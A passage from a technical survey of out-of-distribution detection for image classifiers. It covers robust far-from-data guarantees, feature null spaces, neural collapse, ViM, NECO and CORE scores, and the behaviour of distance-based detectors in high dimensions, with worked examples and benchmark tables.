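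Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combine an ordinary classifier with a second network that estimates the probability $p(i\mid x)$ that an input is ID:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac1K\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big)$$

The second network ends in ReLU units, whose outputs can't be negative, followed by a final layer with only negative weights. If any of those outputs grows without limit along a ray, the network's logit falls without limit, so $p(i\mid x)$ tends to zero and every class probability tends to $1/K$. The proof assumes this growth, which Meinke and colleagues found in every case they checked. On CIFAR-10 the combined model had 94.99% accuracy, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary classifier.

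This guarantee applies only in the limit of large distance from the data. Meinke and colleagues note that the earlier Gaussian mixture method outperformed ordinary training with outliers only on inputs very far from the data, such as uniform noise. This fits the evidence that natural images are rarely that far away.

Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, gives a weaker guarantee. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks trained on regression tasks, a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the data. Experiments with small networks were consistent with this. But bounded logits can still give confident predictions. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 gives a softmax confidence of 0.993.

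### A test on street scenes

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) tests extrapolation in a detector for unknown objects on roads. A small network receives features from DINOv2 and estimates the probability that each part of the image belongs to an unknown object. Its training outliers are objects cut from other photographs and pasted into street scenes.

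They compared a standard binary classifier with an evidential one, which outputs an amount of evidence for "known", $e_0$, and for "unknown", $e_1$. The predicted probability of an unknown object is

$$p=\frac{e_1+1}{e_0+e_1+2}$$

With almost no evidence for either answer, $p$ is close to 0.5. Large, equal amounts of evidence also give 0.5, but the high total then shows that the network was trained on many similar, ambiguous examples.

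Hölle and colleagues plotted the average $p$ against the cosine distance between a feature vector and the nearest class mean. The standard classifier gave high probabilities of an unknown object even to features very unlike the training data, while the evidential classifier gave lower ones. They call the standard classifier's behaviour overconfident extrapolation. But a high probability is correct for a truly unknown object, so the plot alone doesn't establish that the evidential classifier detects unknown objects better.

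The benchmark results do favour it. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown-object pixels, it wrongly flagged an average of 2.5% of known pixels across five datasets, compared with 4.4% for the standard classifier. One likely reason is that rare known objects also have unusual features, and a less confident "unknown" prediction avoids some false alarms on them.

Cosine distance ignores length, so the plot covers unusual directions but not positions far out along a familiar one. The evidential network isn't guaranteed to return $p$ to 0.5 at those positions either. It computes evidence by exponentiating the outputs of a leaky ReLU network, which eventually change linearly along a ray. If one output rises faster than the other, $p$ tends to 0 or 1. It returns to 0.5 only if both outputs fall, or if both rise at the same rate and have equal constant terms.

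## Deviations in directions the classifier ignores

Point E in the worked example lies ten units to the side of a class centre. Distance-based scores catch it, but logit-based scores miss it because moving in that direction doesn't change the logits. Real classifiers often have hundreds of such directions. Distance-based and residual scores can detect deviations along them, but only if the encoder makes novel inputs deviate that way.

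### The visible and invisible parts of a feature vector

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so $z$ affects them only through the products $(w_c-w_j)\cdot z$. Just $K-1$ of these difference vectors generate all the others, because

$$w_c-w_j=(w_c-w_1)-(w_j-w_1)$$

The differences therefore span a subspace of at most $K-1$ dimensions. The projection of $z$ onto that subspace is its visible part, and the remainder, which is orthogonal to the subspace, is its invisible part. Changing the invisible part does not change any softmax probability.

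With 10 classes and 512 features, the visible part has at most 9 dimensions and the invisible part at least 503. A step in a random direction has, on average, 98% of its squared length in the invisible part. The maximum logit and energy scores also change when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount, which can add one visible dimension. No dimension is added if the class weight vectors sum to zero, as they almost did in Dietterich and Guyer's networks.

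The number of feature dimensions that do not affect the softmax output depends on how many features and classes the model has. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. The differences between its class weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so at least 1,049 dimensions have no effect. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, and the weight differences of 1,000 classes can span all of them, in which case every direction affects the output.

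*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that maximum softmax probability (MSP) still loses information in that case, because it reduces all the logits to one number. At any point in feature space, a small step changes the MSP noticeably only if it has a component along the gradient. Steps in the other 767 directions have no first-order effect. The same is true of every smooth single-number score, including the Mahalanobis distance. A large step at right angles to the gradient can still change such a score, whereas a step of any size in the invisible part never changes the MSP.

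Images can reach positions like E. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Cook, Zare and Gader altered images heavily but changed their features only in directions that don't affect the logits. The altered images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier remained highly confident about them.

### The head's null space and the low-variance directions

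The directions that leave all the logits unchanged form the null space of the head, which depends only on the head's weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the directions in which ID features vary least, which depend only on the data.

The directions PCA discards can be completely different from the directions the classifier ignores. Suppose the second feature in the worked example had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, perhaps because it responds to lighting. The overall variances would be 17 along $z_1$ and 100 along $z_2$. PCA with one principal direction would then keep $z_2$, and the residual would be $|z_1|$, which measures the only direction the head uses. Point C, in the gap between the classes, would have a residual of zero, so the residual would not flag it as unusual.

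ID features can also vary a lot within the null space. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) measured this in CIFAR classifiers trained on classes of very unequal size. Rare classes often had more scatter in the null space than common ones, and their feature vectors were up to about 1.5 times as long. A single threshold on the length of the null-space component would therefore tend to flag inputs from rare known classes along with novel ones.

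A head with no exact null space still has directions with little influence on the logits. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) uses a singular value decomposition of the head's weights to rank directions by influence and divide them into a decisive and an insignificant group. The insignificant part of the features separated ID from far-OOD inputs better than the full features. For near-OOD inputs, methods that adjust the activations before computing logits worked better on the decisive part alone.

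*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) compared several ways of choosing a 16-dimensional subspace for each class on seven networks, and the choice also mattered more for near-OOD inputs. On far-OOD inputs, every choice except a random subspace came within 0.82 percentage points of the best AUROC on every network. On near-OOD inputs, the best choice varied by network. The subspace the paper recommends was best on only one of the seven, but every alternative did much worse on at least one network.

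*MaRS* (2026) examined residuals on medical microscope images and found that fewer than a third of the residual directions contained over 90% of the residuals' ID variance. Relative to ID residuals, OOD deviations were 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the rest. Residual length weights all directions equally, so *MaRS* instead uses a Mahalanobis distance within the residual space.

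### Neural collapse

The null space and the low-variance directions become more alike late in training, through a process called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in networks trained well beyond the point where they classify every training input correctly. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, summarize its four properties:

1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
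2. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them.
3. The weight vector of each class lines up with its class mean.
4. The classifier's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The second property determines the angle. Let $m_c=\mu_c-\mu_0$ be the centred class means, all of length $r$, with the same angle $\theta$ between every pair. If the classes are equally common, the centred means sum to zero, so

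$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_c m_c\Big\rVert^2=Kr^2+K(K-1)r^2\cos\theta$$

and $\cos\theta=-1/(K-1)$. Two classes lie in opposite directions, three lie 120° apart, and ten lie about 96° apart. This arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, needs $K-1$ dimensions. A ViT-B/16 with 768 features can't form it exactly for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

If collapse were complete, the centred class means would span all the variation in the ID training features (by the first property) and the directions that affect the softmax output (by the third). The PCA residual would then measure exactly the part of a feature vector that does not affect the softmax output. In practice collapse is partial, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers have observed the trend in many architectures before training reaches complete collapse.

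Neural collapse could make novel inputs easier or harder to detect by their distance from the class subspace. ID features lose nearly all their variation outside this subspace, so a small deviation from it should stand out more. But the encoder may also stop responding to whatever would have caused the deviation, and then novel features lie in the subspace too. The four properties of neural collapse describe training inputs, so they don't determine which effect is larger.

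Papers disagree about whether neural collapse helps or harms out-of-distribution detection, and even about what one study shows. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that collapse improves detection, while a later paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, cites it as evidence that collapse does harm. The study's title links neural collapse with "improved" detection, which favours the first reading. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that detection got worse with a training term that forces each class into a tight cluster, but its preferred method normalizes feature length, which the paper describes as inducing collapse early.

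### ViM and the length of the residual

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the energy score. It first moves the origin of the feature space to a point where the head's biases drop out. It then finds the principal subspace by PCA and multiplies the length of the residual, $\lVert r\rVert$, by a constant:

$$\ell_{\text{virtual}}=\alpha\lVert r\rVert,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{average maximum logit}}{\text{average residual length}}$$

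Both averages come from training inputs. ViM adds this virtual logit to the $K$ real ones, and its score is the softmax probability of the virtual class. Ranking inputs by that probability is equivalent to ranking them by

$$\alpha\lVert r\rVert-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score at $T=1$. A higher value means more likely OOD.

For example, suppose the average maximum logit is 10 and the average residual length is 5, so $\alpha=2$. An input with an energy score of 10 and a residual length of 5 has a virtual probability of 0.5. With the same logits and a residual length of 8, the virtual logit rises to 16 and the probability to 0.998.

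Wang and colleagues tested the score on BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also measured the average residual of each OOD dataset, which is rare direct evidence of where OOD inputs lie in feature space.

| | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average residual length | 4.65 | 5.04 | 5.16 | 8.16 |
| AUROC, residual alone | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.977 |
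| AUROC, energy | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.636 | 0.811 |
| AUROC, Mahalanobis | 0.857 | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.973 |
| AUROC, ViM | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.989 |

The residual's AUROC is higher on datasets where its average length is greater. Textures images lie furthest from the ID subspace, and the residual detects them much better than energy does. The iNaturalist images lie closest, and the residual does worse than energy on them. Two other scores beat ViM on iNaturalist. Energy does poorly on ImageNet-O partly because the dataset's creators selected images that fool detectors.

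The residual was less useful on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Its AUROC averaged 0.929 over the four datasets, compared with 0.949 for energy, 0.960 for Mahalanobis and 0.962 for ViM. Wang and colleagues kept 512 of that network's 768 dimensions as the principal subspace, and the head may well use some of the remaining 256 low-variance directions.

### NECO and the angle to the ID subspace

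NECO divides the length of the feature vector's projection onto the principal subspace by the length of the whole vector:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(z)=\frac{\lVert P^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

where the columns of $P$ are the top principal directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between $z$ and the subspace, so it is 1 inside the subspace and 0 at right angles to it.

Dividing by length matters for short feature vectors. Suppose a typical ID vector has length 10 and a residual of length 2, and a novel vector has length 1 and lies entirely outside the subspace, so its residual also has length 1. Judged by residual length, the novel input is more familiar than the ID input. NECO scores the novel input 0 and the ID input 0.98.

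Something similar may have happened when Ben Ammar and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, residual length had an AUROC of 0.460, so the OOD images tended to have smaller residuals than the ID images. NECO's AUROC was 0.703 and the maximum logit's was 0.754, so most of the useful signal on this near-OOD pair was evidently in the part of the features visible to the classifier.

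Ben Ammar and colleagues based NECO on a pattern they observed when training a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. As training progressed, the cosine between each ID class mean and the mean of an OOD dataset moved towards zero. They call this ID/OOD orthogonality and prove that, together with the first two properties of neural collapse, it gives the OOD mean a NECO score of zero.

The theorem concerns only the OOD mean, as the NECO paper acknowledges. Suppose the ID classes have means at $(4,0)$ and $(-4,0)$, and half the OOD inputs lie at $(3,1)$ and half at $(-3,1)$. The OOD mean is then $(0,1)$, which is orthogonal to both class means and has a NECO score of 0, but every OOD input scores 0.95.

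Their plots of the first two principal components show OOD features around the origin, which fits short feature vectors as well as sideways deviations.

Comparing NECO with NuSA, an earlier score by Cook, Zare and Gader, tests whether it matters if the subspace comes from the data or the weights. NuSA computes the same ratio as NECO, but projects onto the subspace the head uses instead of the one PCA finds. On the ResNet-18, the average AUROC was 0.913 for NECO and 0.907 for NuSA with CIFAR-10 as the training set, and 0.794 for both with CIFAR-100. We would expect this close agreement if collapse had aligned the two subspaces.

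On transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply NECO by the maximum logit, so those results don't show how well the angle works alone. The product missed 27.5% of OOD images on an ImageNet ViT-B/16, compared with 33.1% for the maximum logit and 29.5% for ViM. It worked less well on DeiT, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network.

### CORE and the direction of the residual

ViM and NECO measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the subspace. *CORE* measures which way the leftover part points. It removes only the component along the weight vector of the predicted class $\hat c$:

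$$z_\perp=z-\frac{z\cdot w_{\hat c}}{\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat c}$$

For each class, CORE averages this residual over training inputs to get a typical direction, $\bar d_c$. A new input's membership score is the cosine between $z_\perp$ and $\bar d_{\hat c}$. CORE then rescales the membership and energy scores to have the same mean and spread on ID data, and adds them.

With 10 classes and 512 features in $z$, this residual has 511 dimensions, and up to 9 of them still affect the logits of other classes. Only the part of the membership signal in the head's null space is invisible to logit-based methods, though *CORE* describes the signal as a whole that way.

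The paper tested five networks, each on eight OOD datasets.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Residual direction | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.882 |
| CORE, the sum | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 |
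| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |

*Average AUROC.*

The sum of residual direction and energy beats either score alone on every network. Residual direction alone beats energy on the three ImageNet networks but loses to it on the two CIFAR-100 networks. The average cosines of ID and OOD inputs differed by 0.27 on ViT-B/16 and 0.33 on Swin-B, but by less than 0.09 on all three convolutional networks.

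CORE leads on ImageNet partly because every detector that needs training features received only about 13 images per class. A covariance matrix or a set of neighbours requires much more data than a mean direction does. With the full training set, CORE still led slightly, averaging 0.879 over the three ImageNet networks, compared with 0.863 for the Mahalanobis score on unit-length features.

The averages also hide cases where the residual makes detection worse. On the ResNet-50, adding it to energy raised the AUROC on ImageNet-O from 0.750 to 0.929 and on textures from 0.849 to 0.954. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.703 to 0.676 on a hard set of novel classes that closely resemble ImageNet classes. *CORE* acknowledges this weakness on very similar classes, whose residuals can point in the same direction as those of ID inputs.

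The paper argues that the two scores fail nearly independently because they come from orthogonal parts of $z$. Orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee independence, since two perpendicular coordinates can still be correlated across inputs. The measured correlation on ID inputs was at most 0.32 on four networks and 0.49 on the WideResNet.

### When novel features stay in the class subspace

All these methods work only if novel inputs have an unusual component outside the directions that dominate the ID features. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that this component can vanish when all the training images come from one domain, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. *Domain Feature Collapse* described the same loss of domain information. Yang and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, penalizing large weights removes from the features themselves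 every direction that carries no information about the label.

Their theorem about nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance has two main conditions. Let $P$ project onto the class subspace and $P_\perp$ onto everything outside it.

1. ID and OOD features both have little length outside the subspace, so that the average of $\lVert P_\perp z\rVert^2$ is at most $\tau^2$ for each group.
2. Inside the subspace, the two groups nearly match. If each ID feature is paired with a suitable OOD feature, their projections are on average at most $\varepsilon$ apart.

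The conclusion is that the kNN scores of the two groups have nearly the same distribution. The reason is short. Moving a feature vector changes its distance to the $k$-th neighbour by no more than the length of the move, and for each pair

$$\lVert z-z'\rVert\leq\lVert Pz-Pz'\rVert+\lVert P_\perp z\rVert+\lVert P_\perp z'\rVert$$

The right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon+2\tau$ on average. This bounds the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions, which is the average amount one group's scores must shift to match the other's.

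The published bound on the difference in kNN scores is at most $\varepsilon+4\tau^2$. This is too small when $\tau$ is small, because the proof mixes distances with squared distances. For example, suppose ID features fill the subspace densely, and OOD features have the same projections onto it but lie 0.1 away from it. The kNN scores then differ by about 0.1, but the published bound is at most 0.04.

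In the same example, the scores differ by only 0.1, but every OOD input is further from the training data than every ID input, so the AUROC is 1. Close scores make detection fail only if the difference is small compared with the spread of the ID scores.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to the Mahalanobis distance, which normally magnifies deviations in low-variance directions. Implementations often add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance for numerical stability, which limits the magnification. If ID features have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, an OOD deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance without the constant, but only about 1 with $\lambda=0.01$. Whether the detector catches such a deviation therefore depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the features.

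MSP and energy fail when novel inputs' projections onto the subspace match those of in-distribution inputs and the head barely responds to anything outside the subspace. If the head doesn't respond at all, these scores fail even when the novel inputs are far from the subspace, as at point E.

The experiments used a ResNet-50 on eight single-domain datasets, with images from entirely different domains as OOD inputs. The effective rank in the table measures how many directions the ID features occupy. It equals $m$ if their variance is spread evenly over $m$ directions.

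| Training data | Classes | Effective rank | Energy | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 70.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 79.2 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 50.1 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 6.3 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 30.2 |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 14.5 |
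| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |

*Percentage of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.*

On six of the datasets, the features are compressed as predicted, occupying about as many directions as there are classes, out of 2,048. The Mahalanobis score still works well on several of these datasets. On kidney tissue, it wrongly flags 3.7% of in-distribution images, compared with 79.2% for the energy score. These results are consistent with novel inputs still deviating in directions that the classifier's head ignores.

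The paper's measurements support this reading. In 38 of 40 training runs, OOD features had more squared length outside the class subspace than ID features. The theorem's first condition can still hold, since both amounts may be small, but the difference was evidently large enough to help the Mahalanobis score separate OOD from ID inputs.

Compression also doesn't predict which datasets are hard. The Rocks dataset has by far the highest effective rank, meaning its features are the least compressed, but it has the second-worst Mahalanobis result. The Rocks network had only 1,245 training images and 67% accuracy, so its features may have been poor for other reasons. Yang and colleagues also propose a training method that restores variation outside the class subspace.

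Novel classes from the same domain were much harder to detect. On average, Mahalanobis, kNN and energy each wrongly flagged 70% to 74% of ID images. With unmodified DINOv2 features, a Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged 1.1% of ID images when the OOD images came from other domains, but 81.2% when they showed novel classes from the same domain.

### What a projection misses

An input can also lie inside the ID subspace but in an unusual place. In the worked example, NECO with $z_1$ as its only principal direction reduces to the same formula as fDBD, so it misses point D as well. NECO also gives a perfect score to a point in the gap at $(0.5,0)$, although that point's energy score is low.

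Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, report a failure of this kind from their earlier work on image classifiers. Some simple anomalies stayed within the dominant ID directions, and the projection didn't separate them cleanly from ID inputs. Zhang et al. show this in a plot but give no miss rate, so it is evidence that the failure occurs but not of how often.

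*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) gives a different explanation for why detectors miss simple patterns. It attributes the misses to neural collapse concentrating most of the features' variation in a few principal directions, and proposes treating the residual outside those directions separately. This would help if simple patterns leave a small trace in the residual, but not if they lie entirely within the principal subspace, as in Zhang and colleagues' case.

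The alternative is to add a score that measures position inside the subspace. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses a Mahalanobis distance for this, along with the squared length of the residual. Zhang and colleagues use energy, which they combine with NECO. They subtract the ID mean from the features before computing NECO, rescale both scores on ID data, and weight NECO at 0.6 and energy at 0.4. They tested the combination on street scenes, scoring each pixel as part of a known or unknown object.

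The AUROC was 0.828 for NECO, 0.817 for energy and 0.854 for the combination. An ensemble of networks, which takes more compute to run, scored 0.812. But with the threshold set to catch 98% of unknown-object pixels, the ensemble wrongly flagged fewer known pixels than the combination. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some difficult known pixels have unusually low energy scores, so a threshold strict enough to catch the last few unknown pixels also flags many of these known pixels.

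## What high dimensions change

The score formulas are the same in 512 dimensions as in two, but ID features lie in different places relative to their class means, so some conclusions from the two-dimensional worked example fail in real feature spaces.

### Class centres are empty

Suppose the features of a class follow a standard Gaussian distribution around the class mean, so each of the $d$ coordinates varies independently with a variance of 1. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), a study of how to evaluate image generators, describes how the distance to the mean behaves as $d$ grows. The squared distance is a sum of $d$ squared deviations, with a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. In 512 dimensions, the squared distance is about 512, give or take 32, and the distance is about 22.6, give or take 0.7.

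| Dimensions | Average distance from the mean | Standard deviation | Share of points within half the average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 5.61 | 0.70 | 0.000004 |
| 512 | 22.62 | 0.71 | Below $10^{-72}$ |

The density of features is still highest at the mean, but very little volume is near it. The volume within a distance $r$ of the mean is proportional to $r^d$, so in 512 dimensions halving the radius leaves only $2^{-512}$ of the volume. Nearly all the features therefore lie in a thin shell some distance from the mean.

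A point at the class mean gets the best possible Mahalanobis score, although no ID feature lands near it. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags squared distances above about 566, so it accepts every point within a distance of about 23.8 from the class mean.

In 512 dimensions, no ID input would come as close to its class centre as point A does in the worked example. A tight cluster of novel inputs at a class centre would therefore be easy to notice from ID data alone, unlike in two dimensions.

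### Typicality tests

One response is to flag inputs that are too close to the centre as well as those that are too far away. The general version uses the entropy $H$ of a distribution, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over inputs drawn from it. An input is typical if its own value is close to that average:

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\leq\varepsilon$$

For a standard Gaussian around $\mu$, the constant terms cancel and the condition becomes

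$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2-d\,\big|\leq\varepsilon$$

which describes a shell of radius about $\sqrt d$. In 512 dimensions, a test that rejects 2.5% of ID inputs on each side accepts distances between 21.2 and 24.0. The cost is a slightly higher outer limit than the 23.8 of the one-sided test.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) developed the test for networks that estimate the probability density of whole images. One such network, Glow, gave images of house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, yet it never generated anything resembling a house number. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that house numbers were like the Gaussian's centre, with high density but almost no chance of occurring.

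The test averages $-\log p(x)$ over a batch of images and compares the result with the average for the training images. With a false alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. When the training images were photographs of faces, CIFAR images had an average closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could separate the two.

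We can infer little about single inputs from these results. Averaging over $M$ inputs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt M$, so a difference that is invisible in one image can be obvious in a batch of 25. But most detectors for classifiers have to work on one input at a time. Nalisnick and colleagues also used generative models rather than classifier features.

They compared their test with one that checks directly whether points lie near the shell of radius $\sqrt d$ in Glow's internal space. When Glow was trained on images of clothing, the shell test flagged 96% of pairs of letter images but no batches of handwritten digits, even with 25 images in each. They note that Glow's internal space needn't be Gaussian, and if it isn't, the shell may be in the wrong place.

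*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that typicality depends on the property measured. The centre of a Gaussian has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is zero, which is typical. The paper adds that a point on the shell looks atypical by this average, which is true of some points but not most. In 512 dimensions, the average of an ID input's coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.04 around zero. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 has a typical length of 22.6, but its average of 1 is more than 22 standard deviations from zero.

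A typicality test on length alone would accept that point. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines typicality with the error in reconstructing the input, which can reflect differences that don't affect length.

### Large deviations in one direction and small ones in many

In two dimensions, a novel input that deviates far enough in any one direction stands out. In 512 dimensions it may not. Suppose novel features vary like ID features but have a mean shifted by a vector $\delta$. Their expected squared distance from the class mean is

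$$d+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

A shift of 5 standard deviations in one coordinate adds $5^2=25$. A shift of only 0.5 in every coordinate adds $512\times0.5^2=128$.

| Shift | Expected squared distance | Rise, in ID standard deviations | Novel inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 in one coordinate | 537 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.5 in every coordinate | 640 | 4.0 | 97% |

*The detector accepts 95% of ID inputs by Mahalanobis distance.*

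The ordinary variation in the other 511 coordinates mostly hides the large shift. Someone who knew which coordinate to check could catch 99.9% of these inputs at the same false alarm rate. In two dimensions, even the ordinary Mahalanobis distance would catch more than 99% of them.

A shift of 0.5 in each of 512 coordinates has a length of 11.3, so it is longer than a shift of 5 in one coordinate. A shift of length 5 adds 25 to the expected squared distance whether it is in one coordinate or spread evenly over all 512. Extra dimensions make detection harder when they add variation without adding any difference between ID and novel inputs. If novelty affects a fixed number of coordinates, the rise in expected squared distance stays the same while the standard deviation grows as $\sqrt{2d}$. If every coordinate shifts by 0.5, the rise grows in proportion to $d$, so detection gets easier. In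 two dimensions, that shift would raise the expected squared distance by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

Checking each coordinate separately reverses the ranking. A detector that accepts an input only if all 512 coordinates are within 3.89 standard deviations of the mean also accepts 95% of ID inputs. It catches 87% of inputs with the large single shift but only 17% of those with the small shifts. Box monitors work similarly and have the same weakness when a deviation doesn't line up with the axes.

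*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no box test with a count of how many activations fall outside their limits. The percentages above assume Gaussian features, so they illustrate the effect of dimension but don't predict miss rates for a real network.

### The useful directions differ between datasets

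Removing irrelevant directions should make a deviation they hide easier to detect. If only 32 of the 512 coordinates are kept, including the one with the shift of 5, the shift raises the expected squared distance from 32 to 57. That increase is about three standard deviations, compared with 0.8 when all 512 coordinates are used.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They ran principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. On the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and their linear oracle.

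Like the oracle, this choice requires OOD features, so it isn't possible in a working detector. It also didn't transfer between datasets. On one transformer, the 32 components chosen for the novel classes of ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but significantly worsened it on textures and iNaturalist.

Methods that select directions from ID data alone helped much less. For the transformers on ImageNet-OOD, the relative Mahalanobis score and ViM performed little or no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse. All of them performed worse than the Mahalanobis score with the chosen components.

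Selecting directions could probably achieve more than this experiment shows. Principal component analysis ranks directions by total variance, and the difference between ID and OOD inputs is only one source of variance. A direction with a small but consistent difference between them could fall outside the top 256 components.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that describing the ID features more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection. They started with the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis score normally uses on a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally variable. As they did this, the fit to held-out ID features got worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. The usual covariance magnifies deviations in directions where ID features vary little, and in this network those directions apparently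 weren't the ones that distinguished the novel classes.

### Gaps between equally distant classes

In $d$ dimensions, at most $d+1$ points can all be the same distance apart, so a plane allows only three. The means of ten classes can be equally far apart in nine dimensions, and neural collapse favours this arrangement. Every class is then a neighbour of every other class, which gives 45 pairs with a gap between them. With 1,000 classes, there would be 499,500 such pairs.

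When ten class means are all the same distance $D$ apart, the centre of all ten is a different point from the midpoint between any two. The midpoint is $0.5D$ from its two means and $0.87D$ from each of the other eight. The centre is $0.67D$ from every mean, so it isn't particularly close to any pair. A plot that arranges the ten classes around a circle shows the centre and the midpoints between opposite classes in the same place, so a reader can't tell which of these positions a novel input in the middle occupies.

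Extra dimensions also make gaps harder to detect by distance. Suppose we add 510 coordinates to the worked example, all standard Gaussian for both classes, and the classifier ignores them. Novel inputs keep the positions of points A to E in the original two coordinates and vary like ID inputs in the rest.

| Point | Two dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| A, near a class centre | Missed | 4% caught |
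| B, inside a class region | Missed | 5% caught |
| C, in the gap | Caught | 11% caught |
| D, far along a class direction | Caught | 59% caught |
| E, far off to the side | Caught | 92% caught |

*Detection by Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with 95% of ID inputs accepted.*

Point C is four standard deviations from both class means, which adds only 16 to a squared distance that normally varies by 32. The softmax and energy scores still catch C every time, because the classifier ignores the new coordinates. In two dimensions, distance seemed to catch everything softmax caught and more, but in this larger space the two kinds of score catch mostly different inputs.

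The effect could be one reason the Mahalanobis score does poorly on novel classes that resemble known ones, since the novel classes may differ from the known ones in only a few directions.

### Distances become similar

Distances between pairs of features also concentrate. Two independent points from a standard Gaussian are on average about 1.8 apart in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 512 dimensions they are about 32 apart, with a standard deviation of only 1.

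Beyer and colleagues asked in 1999 whether the idea of a nearest neighbour is still meaningful in such spaces. For a broad class of distributions, the difference between the furthest and the nearest distance becomes negligible compared with the nearest distance as the number of dimensions grows. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, apply this result to kNN detection. They consider 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of the points must have sides of about 0.9958, because

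$$0.9958^{2048}\approx\frac{10}{50{,}000}$$

The neighbourhood of a point therefore covers almost the full range of every coordinate. In nine dimensions, its sides would need to be only 0.39 long.

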